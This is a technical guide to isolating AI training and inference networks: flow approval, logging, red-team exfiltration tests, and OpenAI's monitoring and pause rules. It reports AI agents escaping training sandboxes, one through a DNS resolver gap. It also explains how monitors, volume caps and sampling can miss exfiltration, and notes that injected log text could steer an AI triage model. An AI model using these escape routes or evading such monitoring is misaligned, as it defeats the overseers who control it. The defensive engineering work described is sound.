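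Anthropic now plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. Nevo recommends a similar order, starting with small pilot facilities that run models but don't pretrain them. Inference is easier to start with because each site can run its own copy of a finished model without exchanging results with other sites at every step.

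## Authorise and log what crosses a boundary

Even an air-gapped network needs transfers, and a connected one has many more. The operator has to decide in advance what may cross each boundary and record what does. For example, under the six-segment table, a model may be released from the weight store to the inference segment only with two approvals, and the operator has to log each release.

### One flow from request to removal

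Suppose a company wants to put a one-terabyte model, model 7, into public service. An engineer on the serving team adds a request to the repository that holds the network's rules:

```yaml
flow: promote-model-7
opened_by: inference-loader
to: weight store, port 443
may: read approved/model-7/
purpose: load model 7 for public release
data_class: weights approved for release
owner: serving lead
approvers: [release approver 1, release approver 2]
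opens: 2026-12-04 02:00 UTC
closes: 2026-12-04 06:00 UTC
limit: 1.05 TB
```

The purpose lets a reviewer judge whether the flow is still needed. The data class is the sensitivity of the data that will cross the boundary, and software can compare it with the label on the file. The owner is responsible for the flow until it closes. The limit is just above the size of the model, so the loader can't use the same approval to read a second model.

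Software rejects the request if a field is missing or if the segment table doesn't permit the pair. Otherwise, two release approvers read the request, check that the model passed its evaluation, and sign that exact version of the request file. Neither approver may be the engineer who wrote the request. If anyone edits it afterwards, the signatures no longer match.

A deployment program checks the signatures and turns the request into a firewall rule and a read permission on one folder. Nobody edits the firewall by hand, so the repository should always match the rules in force, and the program can raise an alarm when it doesn't. In Kubernetes, an admission controller, which checks each change before the cluster accepts it, can refuse a network policy that has no approved request. In 2024, OpenAI described using admission policies on its research clusters, along with role-based permissions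 that give each workload only the access it needs.

At 02:10 the loader reads the model and keeps a copy inside the inference segment. Servers that restart the following week load that copy, so the flow doesn't have to stay open for them. The next morning, the owner compares the log with the request, expecting one reader, one model and about one terabyte.

The flow closes automatically at 06:00. Many firewalls check their rules only when a connection opens, so the deployment program also has to cut any connection still running under the expired rule. The program then removes the entry and the folder permission, and the repository keeps the history.

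Permanent flows, such as user feedback going to data intake, need a review date instead of a four-hour window. Showing the reviewer when each flow last carried traffic helps. An entry unused for 90 days is a good candidate for removal, although the owner should first check that no rare job depends on it.

### What AC-4 asks for

NIST's catalogue covers this kind of decision in control AC-4, "information flow enforcement". The control requires a system to enforce approved authorisations for the flow of information, both within the system and between connected systems, according to policies the organisation sets. NIST distinguishes this from deciding who may access the information. For example, an evaluator may be authorised to read a checkpoint while a policy enforced under AC-4 prevents them from copying it into the code execution segment.

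SC-7, the control behind deny by default, closes the boundary, and AC-4 governs what may pass through the openings. A firewall rule that names two addresses and a port satisfies AC-4 only weakly, because it does not distinguish a released model from a secret one. NIST's optional enhancements to AC-4 include decisions based on labels attached to the data, human review of specified flows, and measures to stop encrypted data from bypassing the checks.

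AC-4 leaves the organisation to write its own policy, so an operator could enforce a careless policy perfectly and still pass an audit. Anyone assessing a network should ask to see both the policy and the evidence that the firewall applies it.

### When to require two people

Two-person approval protects against a dishonest employee, a stolen login and an honest mistake, but it takes up people's time. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI advises approval by several people for sensitive actions. Thiergart and colleagues require it for critical operations on the models that their SL5 draft covers. Neither wording makes clear which ordinary network changes need such approval.

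The requirement makes most sense for rare decisions where a bad choice would do irreversible damage. The illustrative policy below applies that test.

| Change | Approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model from the weight store | Two people | One stolen copy is enough |
| Raising a limit on outbound volume | Two people | A thief would want the same change |
| Changing who may approve | Two people | It weakens every later approval |
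| Importing a new version of an approved package | One person and automatic checks | Frequent, and easy to reverse |
| Sending commands to sandboxes | Once for each training run | One run may use 26,000 sandboxes |
| Closing a flow | One person, with immediate effect | Waiting helps the attacker |

The last row is easy to get wrong. If a system requires two approvals for every change, someone who notices a theft at night has to wake a colleague for the second approval before stopping it.

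The second approval adds little if the second approver just trusts the first. Suppose each approver would miss one bad request in ten. Two who check independently would both miss one in a hundred, but if the second always agrees with the first, they would still miss one in ten. The approvers should work separately and preferably not report to each other. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

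People who approve transfers of the most valuable weights also become targets for bribery. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of staff sensitivity. Vetting would range from baseline checks to interviews with the person and their references, and monitoring would also increase at higher levels.

Software can take over some routine approvals. OpenAI uses an AI reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. The reviewer receives the planned action and its recent context, and can approve low-risk requests without interrupting the user. This is reasonable for frequent, reversible changes, but an AI reviewer shouldn't count as the second person approving a model release, because someone who can mislead it once may be able to do so every time.

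### What a useful record contains

The log of a boundary crossing should let an investigator connect the traffic with the decision that permitted it. An illustrative record for model 7 looks like this:

```
started            2026-12-04 02:10:31 UTC
ended              2026-12-04 02:24:02 UTC
workload identity  inference-loader, certificate 4c19
source             inference segment, 10.50.0.21
destination        weight store, 10.20.0.10, port 443
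rule               promote-model-7, version 3
decision           allowed
bytes sent         2.1 MB
bytes received     1.0 TB
object             approved/model-7, hash 9e1b...c40d
signature          valid, release key 2
approval           request 418, release approvers 1 and 2
```

Most firewalls and cloud networks produce plain flow logs, which record times, addresses, ports and byte counts, and whether the traffic was allowed. Such a log would show, for example, that a machine at 10.50.0.21 received one terabyte from the weight store.

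A flow log doesn't show which checkpoint the loader read, and that is the most important fact. Checkpoints of the same model are all the same size, so the log would look identical if the loader had read an unreleased version. Only the object's name and hash identify the checkpoint. The address is also weaker evidence of who made the request than the certificate, which identifies the program that held it. Without the rule and approval fields, an investigator would have to ask people whether anyone had authorised the transfer.

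No single device can supply all these fields. The firewall counts the bytes, the weight store records which file it served, and the deployment program holds the approval. Each should log the same request number so that software can join the entries.

Overlapping entries are useful as well. If the weight store reports serving 1.0 terabyte but the firewall counted 1.3, something else used the connection.

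Logs of transfers started by an AI agent need more context. OpenAI says that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, such as a process starting or a connection attempt, and leave defenders to work out why. Its Codex logs therefore include the user's prompt, the approval decisions, the results of each tool the agent used, and whether the proxy allowed or denied each request. An investigator can use them to tell whether an unusual upload came from the user's request or from the agent's own plan.

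### Record everything at the boundary and sample the fabric

Keeping a record of every connection in a large cluster produces far more data than anyone will read. In an illustrative cluster, 10,000 machines each produce 50 flow records a second, at 200 bytes per record:

```
10,000 machines × 50 records   = 500,000 records per second
500,000 records × 200 bytes    = 100 megabytes per second
100 megabytes × 86,400 seconds = 8.6 terabytes per day
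```

Ninety days of these records take up 778 terabytes. A company that trains large models can afford to store them, but searching them all at ten gigabytes per second would take almost 22 hours.

Most of this traffic stays within a segment. If one connection in a thousand crosses a boundary, keeping a full one-kilobyte record of each crossing produces only 43 gigabytes a day. The same search through 90 days of these records takes six and a half minutes.

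| What the operator keeps | Data per day | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A basic record of every flow | 8.6 TB | Which file moved, and who approved it |
| A full record of every boundary crossing | 43 GB | Anything that stays inside a segment |
| One basic flow record in 1,000 | 8.6 GB | Most individual transfers, including large ones |

As the last row shows, a sampled flow log can miss even a large theft. The full log has one entry for each connection, or perhaps one for each minute that the connection stays open. Copying a terabyte over a 10-gigabit link takes about 13 minutes, which produces around 13 entries at one a minute. If the operator keeps one entry in a thousand at random, there is a 98.7% chance of keeping none of them.

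Sampling packets works better inside the fabric because a large transfer contains more packets, so it appears more often in the sample. The switches or network cards have to do the sampling because RDMA traffic bypasses the software on the host. If each of the 10,000 machines sent 400 gigabits per second in packets of 4,000 bytes, recording one packet in a million would produce about 2.2 terabytes a day. Theft of the whole one-terabyte model would leave about 250 entries, theft of a copy compressed sixteenfold would leave about 16, and theft of a password would almost certainly leave none.

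The operator should therefore record every boundary crossing in full, and sample traffic on the fabric to look for large transfers between machines that have no job in common. If investigators need more detail about one group of machines, they can turn on full flow records there for a few days.

### Keep the logs where an intruder can't rewrite them

Guo and Tomlinson place auditing and monitoring in the management zone, next to the job schedulers and identity management. An attacker who takes over that zone could therefore start a job in the training segment and then delete the record of it. The logs are safer in their own segment, with different administrators.

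In the six-segment example, this adds a seventh segment. Its collector takes over the job of fetching logs from management, opening a connection to each of the other six segments and fetching their records every few seconds. The weight store can then deliver its logs without being allowed to open any connections. The change adds six permitted pairs, for a total of 16 out of 42. Firewalls and proxies send their records directly to the collector, so an attacker who controls a server can't delete the firewall and proxy records of what that server did.

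The log collector needs access to every segment, which makes it attractive to attackers. Each of its connections should therefore reach only one read-only log service.

Write-once storage prevents anyone, even an administrator, from altering or deleting a record before a set date. NIST lists it among its measures for protecting audit records and also asks operators of high-impact systems to keep those records on a physically separate system. Write-once storage preserves false entries along with true ones, and it can't recover records that never arrived. Each source should therefore number its records and report at regular intervals, so that a gap in the numbering or a missed report triggers an alert.

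Logs can be as sensitive as the systems they describe. Prompts may contain medical questions, customer contracts or unreleased code, and a decrypting proxy's log may contain credentials that the proxy failed to remove. Even a list of connections can show an intruder how the network is laid out. The operator can store connection records, which contain no prompts or files, separately from content. On-call staff can search the connection records, but anyone who wants to read content needs an open investigation and a second person's approval.

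The content store also needs a shorter retention period. Write-once storage can conflict with a legal duty to erase a user's data, because nobody can delete the record in time. One solution is to encrypt each user's content with a separate key, store the key elsewhere, and destroy it when the data must be erased.

Log entries can include text that an attacker wrote, and that text might contain instructions for an AI model that reads the logs. A model that sorts alerts should therefore be unable to open connections or delete records, and people should check a sample of the alerts it dismisses.

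### Denied connections

On a deny-by-default network, every refused connection is an attempt to use a path nobody had approved. Refusals are therefore a better warning than ordinary traffic, which is mostly legitimate. But most refusals are also harmless, such as when a library tries to send usage statistics, a job has an old address in its settings, or an engineer mistypes a name.

Suppose each of the 10,000 machines has five refused connections a day. Checking all 50,000 at two minutes each would take 1,667 hours. A filter that wrongly flagged only 1% of them would still raise 500 false alarms a day, and staff who see that many soon stop looking carefully.

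Software can group refusals with the same program and destination, so that a misconfigured library produces one item to fix instead of 9,000 alerts. The groups should then be ranked by where they come from. The weight store in the example never needs to open a connection, so a single refused attempt from it is worth waking someone for. Refusals from the code execution segment are routine, because code written by models tries many different things. A refusal from the host server around a sandbox is more serious, because it may mean that the code has escaped. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an attempt of that kind on 9 July, during the Hugging Face incident.

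OpenAI also uses AI to reduce the burden. When security software on an employee's computer reports unusual behaviour by Codex, an AI agent examines the original request, the tools used, the approvals and any decision to allow or block network access. The security team then uses its analysis to decide whether the behaviour was expected, an honest mistake or worth escalating. OpenAI hasn't published a false-alarm rate for this system. The company counts how often its network rules block Codex or prompt the user, which shows where the rules need adjusting.

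A lack of refusals is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. An attacker who uses an approved path produces none.

### OpenAI's 30-minute limits

In August 2026 OpenAI set deadlines for responding when its monitoring, which is not a network-flow log, finds a model doing something worrying. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning, tool use and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

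OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as a requirement, which is slightly stronger than OpenAI's wording. The first limit is also a target, and it is measured from when monitoring flags the activity, which may be long after the activity began.

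For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitoring is mandatory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools. For the Astra models, it applies to all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the inference it covers.

The two limits together allow up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause. In that time, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 4.5 terabytes, enough for several copies of model 7. Capping the connection at one megabit per second would reduce that to 450 megabytes. A one-hour deadline therefore protects weights only if outbound volume is also strictly limited. Since the monitoring covers models, it may miss a human intruder who copies files without using one.

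*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training sandbox used a gap in the network filtering to query an outside chatbot. An alert came about 12 minutes after the first query got through, and an OpenAI staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, well within the rule's first deadline. But the automatic stop failed, and staff shut the run down manually about 150 minutes after the alert, missing the second deadline by about two hours.

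The agent got out through a DNS resolver, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. A flow log for the sandbox would normally show only short exchanges with the resolver, which look like ordinary name lookups. A log of the names looked up could have shown the questions leaving the sandbox, which is a good reason to send DNS records to the same log segment as firewall records.

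OpenAI has since worked on the step that failed. OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes a central system that connects to every research workload running a model and halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. If Control Room goes down, the models stop too. Control Room doesn't shorten the time people take to decide, so an automatic trigger matters. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that safeguards OpenAI published on 18 November automatically stop a job if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

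## Keep the work running and count the cost

A deny-by-default network costs money to build and sometimes stops legitimate work. The operator should measure these two problems separately because they have different remedies. The example below assumes a cluster of 1,024 accelerators at $2 an hour each, or $17.9 million a year in total, and staff time at $150 an hour.

| Cost | Assumption | First year |
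|---|---|---|
| Engineering to migrate | Two engineers for a year, once | $600,000 |
| Jobs broken by a missing dependency | 24 failures that each idle the cluster for three hours | $147,000 |
| Waiting for approvals | 500 requests, with two hours of lost work each | $150,000 |
| Slower debugging and patching | 20 researchers each lose an hour a week for 48 weeks | $144,000 |
| Added delay | Training runs 0.5% slower | $90,000 |
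| Outages of the proxy | Four two-hour outages that idle half the accelerators | $8,000 |

Recurring costs come to about $539,000, or 3% of the cluster's price, and migration raises the first-year total to 6.4%. Staff time accounts for more than three-quarters of that total, so an operator who counts only idle accelerators will miss most of the cost.

The operator also needs figures from before the change. Jobs on an open network fail too, for example when a public package index goes down, and internal copies prevent some of those failures. The effect of isolation is the difference between the figures before and after the change. For patching, a useful measure is the time between a supplier publishing a fix and the last machine installing it. Engineers can no longer download diagnostic tools during a failure, so debugging is faster if the operator prepares a container image with the usual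 ones.

### A blocked dependency on 1,024 accelerators

Suppose a training job starts on a Friday evening and tries to download a small file that tells it how to split text into tokens. The new rules block the public website that hosts the file. The accelerators wait for three hours while an engineer finds the cause and imports a copy:

```
1,024 accelerators × $2 per hour × 3 hours = $6,144
```

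Two engineers working on the problem for those three hours would add $900. If the scheduler gave the accelerators to another job after ten minutes, it would limit the cost of idle time to $341.

Pre-fetching avoids the problem. Each job comes with a list of the files, packages and container images it needs, and the fetcher in data intake brings them inside before the job joins the queue. A start-up check then tests the list on a single server, under the same network rules as the full job:

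```
run-43 start-up check, on 1 of 128 servers
container image      present, hash matches
412 packages         present, hashes match
tokenizer file       MISSING, no internal copy
training data        first and last files readable
checkpoint folder    test file written and deleted
result               FAIL, job stays in the queue
```

A two-minute check costs about 53 cents on one server with eight accelerators, compared with $68 on the whole cluster. If the check doesn't write a test file, a job may train for an hour before its first checkpoint fails to save, which wastes another $2,048.

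The check can miss files that the job requests only at the end, such as a test set for the final evaluation. A short rehearsal that runs one training step, saves one checkpoint and starts one evaluation will find most of these.

Firewalls inside the cluster should refuse forbidden connections explicitly instead of silently dropping them. A program that receives a refusal can report an error at once instead of waiting for its time limit to run out. An outage at OpenAI on 4 December 2024 shows how much harm such waiting can do. An upgrade cut the company's identity system off from its DNS cache, so requests stalled for 30 seconds before the system fell back on a stored address. The requests could then succeed, but many users' programs had already timed out, and 45% of API requests ended in errors. The problem lasted 90 minutes.

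### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is the best public example of a large developer tightening its network while research was under way.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What it did before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| July, right after the incident | Frontier models in research clusters, on runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | Restored a restricted path for running code, then assessed each workload |
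| Before 18 August, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hardened and attacked its own research environments, and extended its monitoring |
| Still on hold on 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Began smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment |
| Still paused on 18 August | A significant number of workloads involving its Astra models | Began moving them to new environments, with safety and alignment work first |
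| From late September | Training of its most capable models | Tightened security and barred internet access |

OpenAI paused parts of its development over safety concerns for the first time in August, according to Fortune (2026). The company told reporters the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. It had also judged that Astra presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy called for a pause at that level. The two-week halt therefore covered more than network isolation, and OpenAI has not published a breakdown.

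If the illustrative cluster stood idle for two weeks, it would cost $688,128, the same as 112 of the Friday-evening failures. OpenAI may have lost proportionately less, because it could use some machines for other work. But the comparison suggests that isolating a network under pressure, while workloads wait to move, can cost much more than the everyday friction of a network that was closed from the start. A later release is a further loss. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay Astra.

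OpenAI's published 20% overhead is for monitoring models and applies only to monitored inference. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) treats it as a fifth of a whole computing cluster. If monitored inference used 40% of a cluster, the overhead would be 8% of the cluster's compute, and none of that would go to firewalls, proxies or sandboxes.

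OpenAI paused training in September after the escape through a DNS resolver, and announced on 23 October that it had resumed. It describes building an "offline world" for its models in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The models now train on cached pages and simulated versions of the internet, according to *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the live internet* (2026), a TechCrunch report carried by Ammon News. TechCrunch notes that nobody knows yet whether this works as well as training on the live web.

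Training now also involves more preparation unrelated to the network. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

### Observe, warn, enforce, widen

An operator can avoid much of the disruption by introducing the rules in stages. The conditions for moving on are illustrative.

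| Stage | A connection that is not on the allowlist | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Passes, and the firewall records it | A full training run has finished, and every flow worth keeping has an owner |
| Warn | Passes, and the job's owner gets a message | Two weeks go by without an unexplained warning |
| Enforce on one segment | Fails in that segment | Broken jobs stay below an agreed number for two weeks |
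| Widen | Fails in each segment added | Every segment enforces its rules |

In the six-segment example, the weight store is a good place to start enforcing. It never needs to open a connection, so staff can practise the procedure there by blocking outbound connections, which should break very little. Training can follow, since its connections are predictable.

Sandboxes for capable models and any new workloads should start closed, skipping the first two stages, which both leave the network open. For existing workloads, each stage needs an end date, or the operator may still be sending warnings a year later.

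Even monitoring can cause an outage. In December 2024, OpenAI installed a new telemetry service across its hundreds of Kubernetes clusters to collect data about how its systems were running. According to the company's explanation, quoted by the software developer Willison, the service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to the Kubernetes control system, and the load grew with the size of the cluster. The control system failed in most of the large clusters. Programs then couldn't find each other, because DNS depended on the control system.

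A trial on a small cluster could easily have missed this fault, so the operator should include one large cluster in the trial before extending a change to all of them. The operator should also wait until stored DNS answers have expired, because programs can keep using old answers for a while after DNS breaks, which makes a harmful change look safe.

Staff need a quick way to undo each step. On 16 July 2025, a faulty change removed the DNS records for OpenAI's European API address. Engineers identified the failed step and fixed the problem for most customers within five minutes. When a firewall change goes wrong, staff should restore the previous rules for the affected segment. Opening the whole network would also end the outage, but it would remove protection from every other segment.

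### Emergency access that ends by itself

Some failures must be fixed faster than the normal approval process allows. Suppose a flaw in the inference software is crashing public servers at 3 a.m., and the supplier has just published a fix on a website that the fetcher isn't allowed to reach.

1. The on-call engineer requests access from the package fetcher to that one file, for 60 minutes and up to two gigabytes.
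2. A second on-call person checks the address and approves the request.
3. The firewall and proxy open the path, and the system alerts the security team.
4. The fetcher downloads the file. Staff check the supplier's signature and test the fix on one server before installing it on the rest.
5. After 60 minutes, the firewall and proxy remove the rule and cut any connection that is still using it.
6. The next working day, the owner of the fetcher reviews what it downloaded.

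The devices that enforce an emergency rule should keep its expiry time themselves. If a separate program has to close the path and crashes, the rule becomes permanent. Extending the rule should require a new request and approval.

Emergency access also has to work when the usual tools don't. The telemetry fault disabled the control system that administrators would normally use to remove the faulty service. The operator therefore needs a way into the management network that doesn't depend on the ordinary login service, the proxy or Kubernetes. This route is valuable to an attacker, so staff should keep its credentials offline and treat any unexplained use as a break-in.

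No emergency request should be able to open a path from the weight store to the outside. Sending weights off-site is unlikely to fix an outage, but a thief who had deceived two tired people could use that path to steal the model. If staff need the same emergency rule three times in a few months, the allowlist is probably missing a legitimate entry.

### When a control breaks

If a control fails open, work continues without it when it breaks, while a control that fails closed stops whatever it was supposed to check. The right choice depends on the system and on what failing open would let through.

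| What breaks | What should happen | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The outbound proxy for training | Outside connections stop, and jobs continue on internal copies | New imports wait |
| The program that updates firewall rules for serving | Firewalls keep the last approved rules, and temporary entries still expire | Changes wait |
| The log collector, during a release of weights | The weight store refuses the transfer | The release is late |
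| The safety monitor for a model | The model pauses | Accelerators stand idle |
| The usual route for alerts | Alerts take a second approved route | One more allowlist entry |

Failing closed causes little disruption to training if the operator has done the pre-fetching, because a running job no longer needs the proxy. Public serving can tolerate less interruption, so it needs spare gateways and firewalls. When one fails, traffic should move to another with the same rules instead of bypassing the check.

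Safety monitoring should fail closed, even though that is expensive. OpenAI's automatic stop failed open in September, and Control Room is designed to avoid that weakness.

Protective controls can cause outages. In one incident at OpenAI, an automatic safeguard had paused some scheduling operations, and its interaction with other systems that allocate computing capacity contributed to about 30 minutes of errors and delays across several models. A safeguard that has stopped something should keep alerting staff until they deal with it.

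The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the value of lost computing time also complicates decisions about containing an attack. An on-call engineer may hesitate to pause the illustrative cluster over an ambiguous alert when each idle hour costs $2,048. The operator can decide this in advance by letting on-call staff idle the cluster for up to three hours without asking a manager, and by treating the occasional $6,144 false alarm as a normal expense.

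### How slow approvals weaken the rules

Suppose a researcher needs files from three addresses at a partner company, and each request takes four days. Next time, the researcher asks for the partner's whole domain, and the reviewer, who has a long queue, agrees. This saves them both time, but it makes the allowlist less useful because it now includes addresses that nobody has looked at.

Temporary exceptions accumulate in the same way. If staff grant ten a month and forget to remove one in five, 48 forgotten exceptions will be open after two years. If every exception expires after 30 days unless its owner renews it, about ten will be open at once. Renewal has to take some thought, though, because owners will probably renew everything if they can do it with one click.

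Researchers may also move work off the network altogether. A researcher who is tired of waiting can copy a dataset to a personal cloud account or rent a few accelerators on a company card. The firewall then refuses fewer connections, so the network appears to run more smoothly even though the data has lost its protection. This may show up in expense reports and cloud bills sooner than in network logs.

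Faster approvals usually do more than stricter reminders to keep people from bypassing the rules. Software can approve a new version of an already approved package within minutes, which leaves reviewers free to assess unfamiliar destinations. The operator should track the slowest tenth of requests as well as the average, because the longest delays are most likely to lead people to bypass the rules. If the number of allowlist entries that cover a whole domain and the age of the oldest exception both rise along with approval times, the controls are probably weakening.

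### Does isolation cost a developer its lead?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that separating AI data centres from the internet would require research teams to work inside them. He doubted that the safety benefits justified such a large "tax" for a company acting alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer quoted by TechCrunch objected in September to the idea that the company could simply put its models in a sandbox. Training runs need many kinds of tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build and modify the environments.

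Competition makes the concern more serious. *AI agents are going rogue* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers partly blame recent incidents on the race to release models faster. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models became too capable to control, but withdrew the commitment in February 2026. According to Axios, the company's reasoning addressed what happens when one developer pauses for safety and others continue.

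OpenAI's change in October weakens the claim that isolation is infeasible. About a month after its engineer explained why a sandbox wasn't a simple answer, the company announced that frontier training would have no internet access. The change doesn't refute Adler, who was describing a stricter separation. Cutting models off from the live web doesn't require researchers to move to the data centre.

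Adler's objection also depends on one company restricting its models alone. TechCrunch reports that Anthropic began limiting live internet access for its newest models two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. When the main rivals accept similar restrictions, each is at less of a disadvantage. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the frontier companies also signed a joint letter on "pacing", although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development. At the time, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That claim is hard to accept in full because Anthropic itself has disclosed cases of models breaking into real systems.

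The opposing view is that isolation protects a developer's lead by making it harder for rivals to steal the weights. Isolation can also improve the rest of a company's security, as Anthropic found when it limited outbound traffic.

In the illustrative account, a year's training on the cluster is worth $17.9 million. If a theft destroyed that value, isolation would justify its recurring costs of $539,000 if it lowered the yearly chance of theft by roughly three percentage points. The real threshold could be higher, because the developer still has its own copy after a theft and may keep most of its customers. It could also be lower, because the calculation leaves out the harm that a stolen model or an escaped agent might do to other people.

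Neither side has good measurements. OpenAI reported costs and delays in August but gave no total in dollars, accelerator-hours or lost research. The evidence supports blocking internet access for models in training, since the two leading developers have moved in that direction and are still training models. There is much less evidence about the costs and delays of disconnecting whole research networks, which nobody has publicly measured.

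## Test whether the boundary holds

A written rule can exist without being enforced, as the open connections at Irregular showed. An operator should therefore test the boundary by attacking it before putting weights or agents behind it. An outside assessor can use the same procedure.

### An acceptance procedure

With the log segment added, the illustrative data centre permits 16 of its 42 directed pairs and forbids 26. The time limits below are also illustrative.

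| Test | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the rules | Reads the live rules from every firewall, switch, proxy and storage policy | Every live rule matches a current approval, and nothing has expired |
| Try forbidden connections | Tries all 26 forbidden pairs, and the internet from every segment | Every attempt fails, the far end receives nothing, and the refusal appears in the log within a minute |
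| Send marked data | Sends harmless, recognisable files towards each exit | No marked data gets past a rule or volume limit, and staff get an alert within 15 minutes |
| Break a control | Switches off the proxy, the policy engine and the log collector, one at a time | No forbidden path opens, and staff get an alert within five minutes |
| Repeat | Reruns the first two tests after every change and every night, and all four each quarter | Every test still passes, or staff undo the change |

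The tester should read the rules from the devices and compare them with the repository, which shows only the intended rules. The comparison has to include IPv6 rules, private links and the partition tables of each accelerator fabric.

The tester tries each forbidden pair over IPv4 and IPv6, which takes 52 attempts. From each of the seven segments, the tester also tries to reach an unlisted outside address over both protocols and looks up an unapproved outside name, which adds 21. Software can run all 73 tests in a few minutes.

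A failed attempt proves little by itself. If nothing is listening at the far end, the connection fails whether or not a firewall blocks it. The tester therefore sets up a listener and first reaches it from a place that has permission. Some traffic also needs no reply, so data may get out even though the sender sees an error. A complete record covers both ends:

```
attempt       inference server 12 to training server 3, port 443, IPv6
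control       same listener reached from training server 4
result        refused after 4 ms
listener      received nothing from inference server 12
firewall log  refusal recorded, no matching rule
verdict       PASS
```

Testing one machine per segment is not enough. If 1% of a segment's machines lack the right rules, testing one at random has a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while testing 300 has a 95% chance. Running the check on every machine whenever it starts is safer. An ordinary connection attempt does not test RDMA traffic, so each fabric also needs a test that uses its own protocol.

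The tester should schedule the control failures for a quiet period, with someone ready to restore service. Restarting a few machines while the policy engine is down is worthwhile because they may come up with no rules.

Nightly tests limit how long an accidental opening lasts, but a 10-gigabit link can carry 108 terabytes in a day, so the tests also have to run immediately after each change.

### Exfiltration tests under SC-7(10)

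NIST's control SC-7(10) requires organisations to test for data exfiltration, but each organisation chooses how often. The control sets no pass mark and is not in NIST's high baseline. An operator could therefore meet that baseline, including its deny-by-default rule, without testing whether data can get out.

A useful test file has the size and format of a checkpoint but contains only random numbers and a serial number. If it escapes, nothing sensitive is exposed, and the serial number shows which exit it used. The expected result depends on the exit. In the example allowlist, the proxy should refuse any upload through download-only entries. The alert sender should transmit its fixed templates and nothing from the file. The log forwarder has to send data out, so the tester checks that its transfer stops at the volume limit.

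The tester should send the file in several forms, including compressed and encrypted, because a content filter may recognise only the plain version. Some transfers should also be slow enough to resemble normal traffic. These slow transfers measure the daily chance of detection, which the volume cap depends on. If staff notice six of 20 day-long test transfers, the best estimate is 30%, but the 95% confidence range runs from about 12% to 54%. A cautious operator would set the cap using the 12% figure.

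### Cisco's validated design

In a case study, Cisco (2026) describes an AI system it built in an Atlanta laboratory, with two Kubernetes clusters, ten servers and 16 accelerators. The design has five nested boundaries, from the edge of the company network down to the individual pod. According to the case study, a compromised pod would have to cross all five to send data to the internet.

When Cisco updated the document on 31 August 2026, only the inner three were in place. Cisco had racked the edge firewall but had not configured it. The design specified a default-deny policy for every namespace that runs AI workloads. Cisco had also defined two negative tests, which pass when a connection fails. In one, a pod in a new namespace tries to reach a model before anyone has allowed it to. In the other, an intruder tries to move sideways through the cluster. Cisco had captured no evidence from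 either test, and its failure-injection tests were also pending.

The validation described in the document covers less than a buyer might assume. Cisco tested that its filters could recognise malicious prompts and unsafe answers. It also states that prompts and responses never leave the company, but nobody independently captured outbound traffic in this phase to confirm that.

Cisco's clusters use a network plug-in called Cilium, and their default-deny policy contains an empty rule, `- {}`. This rule blocks all traffic in Cilium's own policy format but allows all traffic in a standard Kubernetes policy. An engineer who copies it from a Cilium policy into a Kubernetes one therefore opens the namespace. Reading the policy may not reveal the mistake, so the only sure test is to attempt a forbidden connection.

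The case study also shows how missing evidence can look like a pass. If two components use different names for the cluster, the traffic viewer shows nothing and gives no obvious error, so an assessor who looks only for violations would find none. The store for detailed traffic records keeps them for 12 hours, so a tester has to export the evidence within that time.

One of the content tests failed. The filter caught data shaped like a US social security number but missed data shaped like a password and an API key. Cisco traced this to the detectors it had enabled, none of which covered credentials. An operator should therefore test a filter with every kind of data it is meant to stop.

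Cisco deserves credit for publishing these gaps, which few vendors do. A buyer can use Cisco's list of pending tests as a starting point for an acceptance test.

### Start with a compromised machine

Acceptance tests try paths that somebody has thought of, so a red-team exercise uses skilled people to look for others. For a deny-by-default network, the exercise should assume the attacker is already inside, because testing whether they can get in mostly tests other defences.

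The operator gives the team administrator rights on one inference server and asks it to get a dummy model file to an outside machine within two weeks. Later exercises can start from a sandbox host, a researcher's account or the internal package store. Only a few managers should know about the exercise, so it also tests the people who respond to alerts.

A team that gets stuck at the first barrier leaves the rest untested. If it has not broken out of the server after three days, the organisers can give it access to the next machine and record that the barrier held. The exercise passes if the dummy file stays inside, no single compromised machine or service opens the network, and staff notice the team before it reaches the weight store. The operator should also check which control stopped each attempt, because if the same firewall stopped all of them, the design depends on that firewall.

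### Automated tests with AI models

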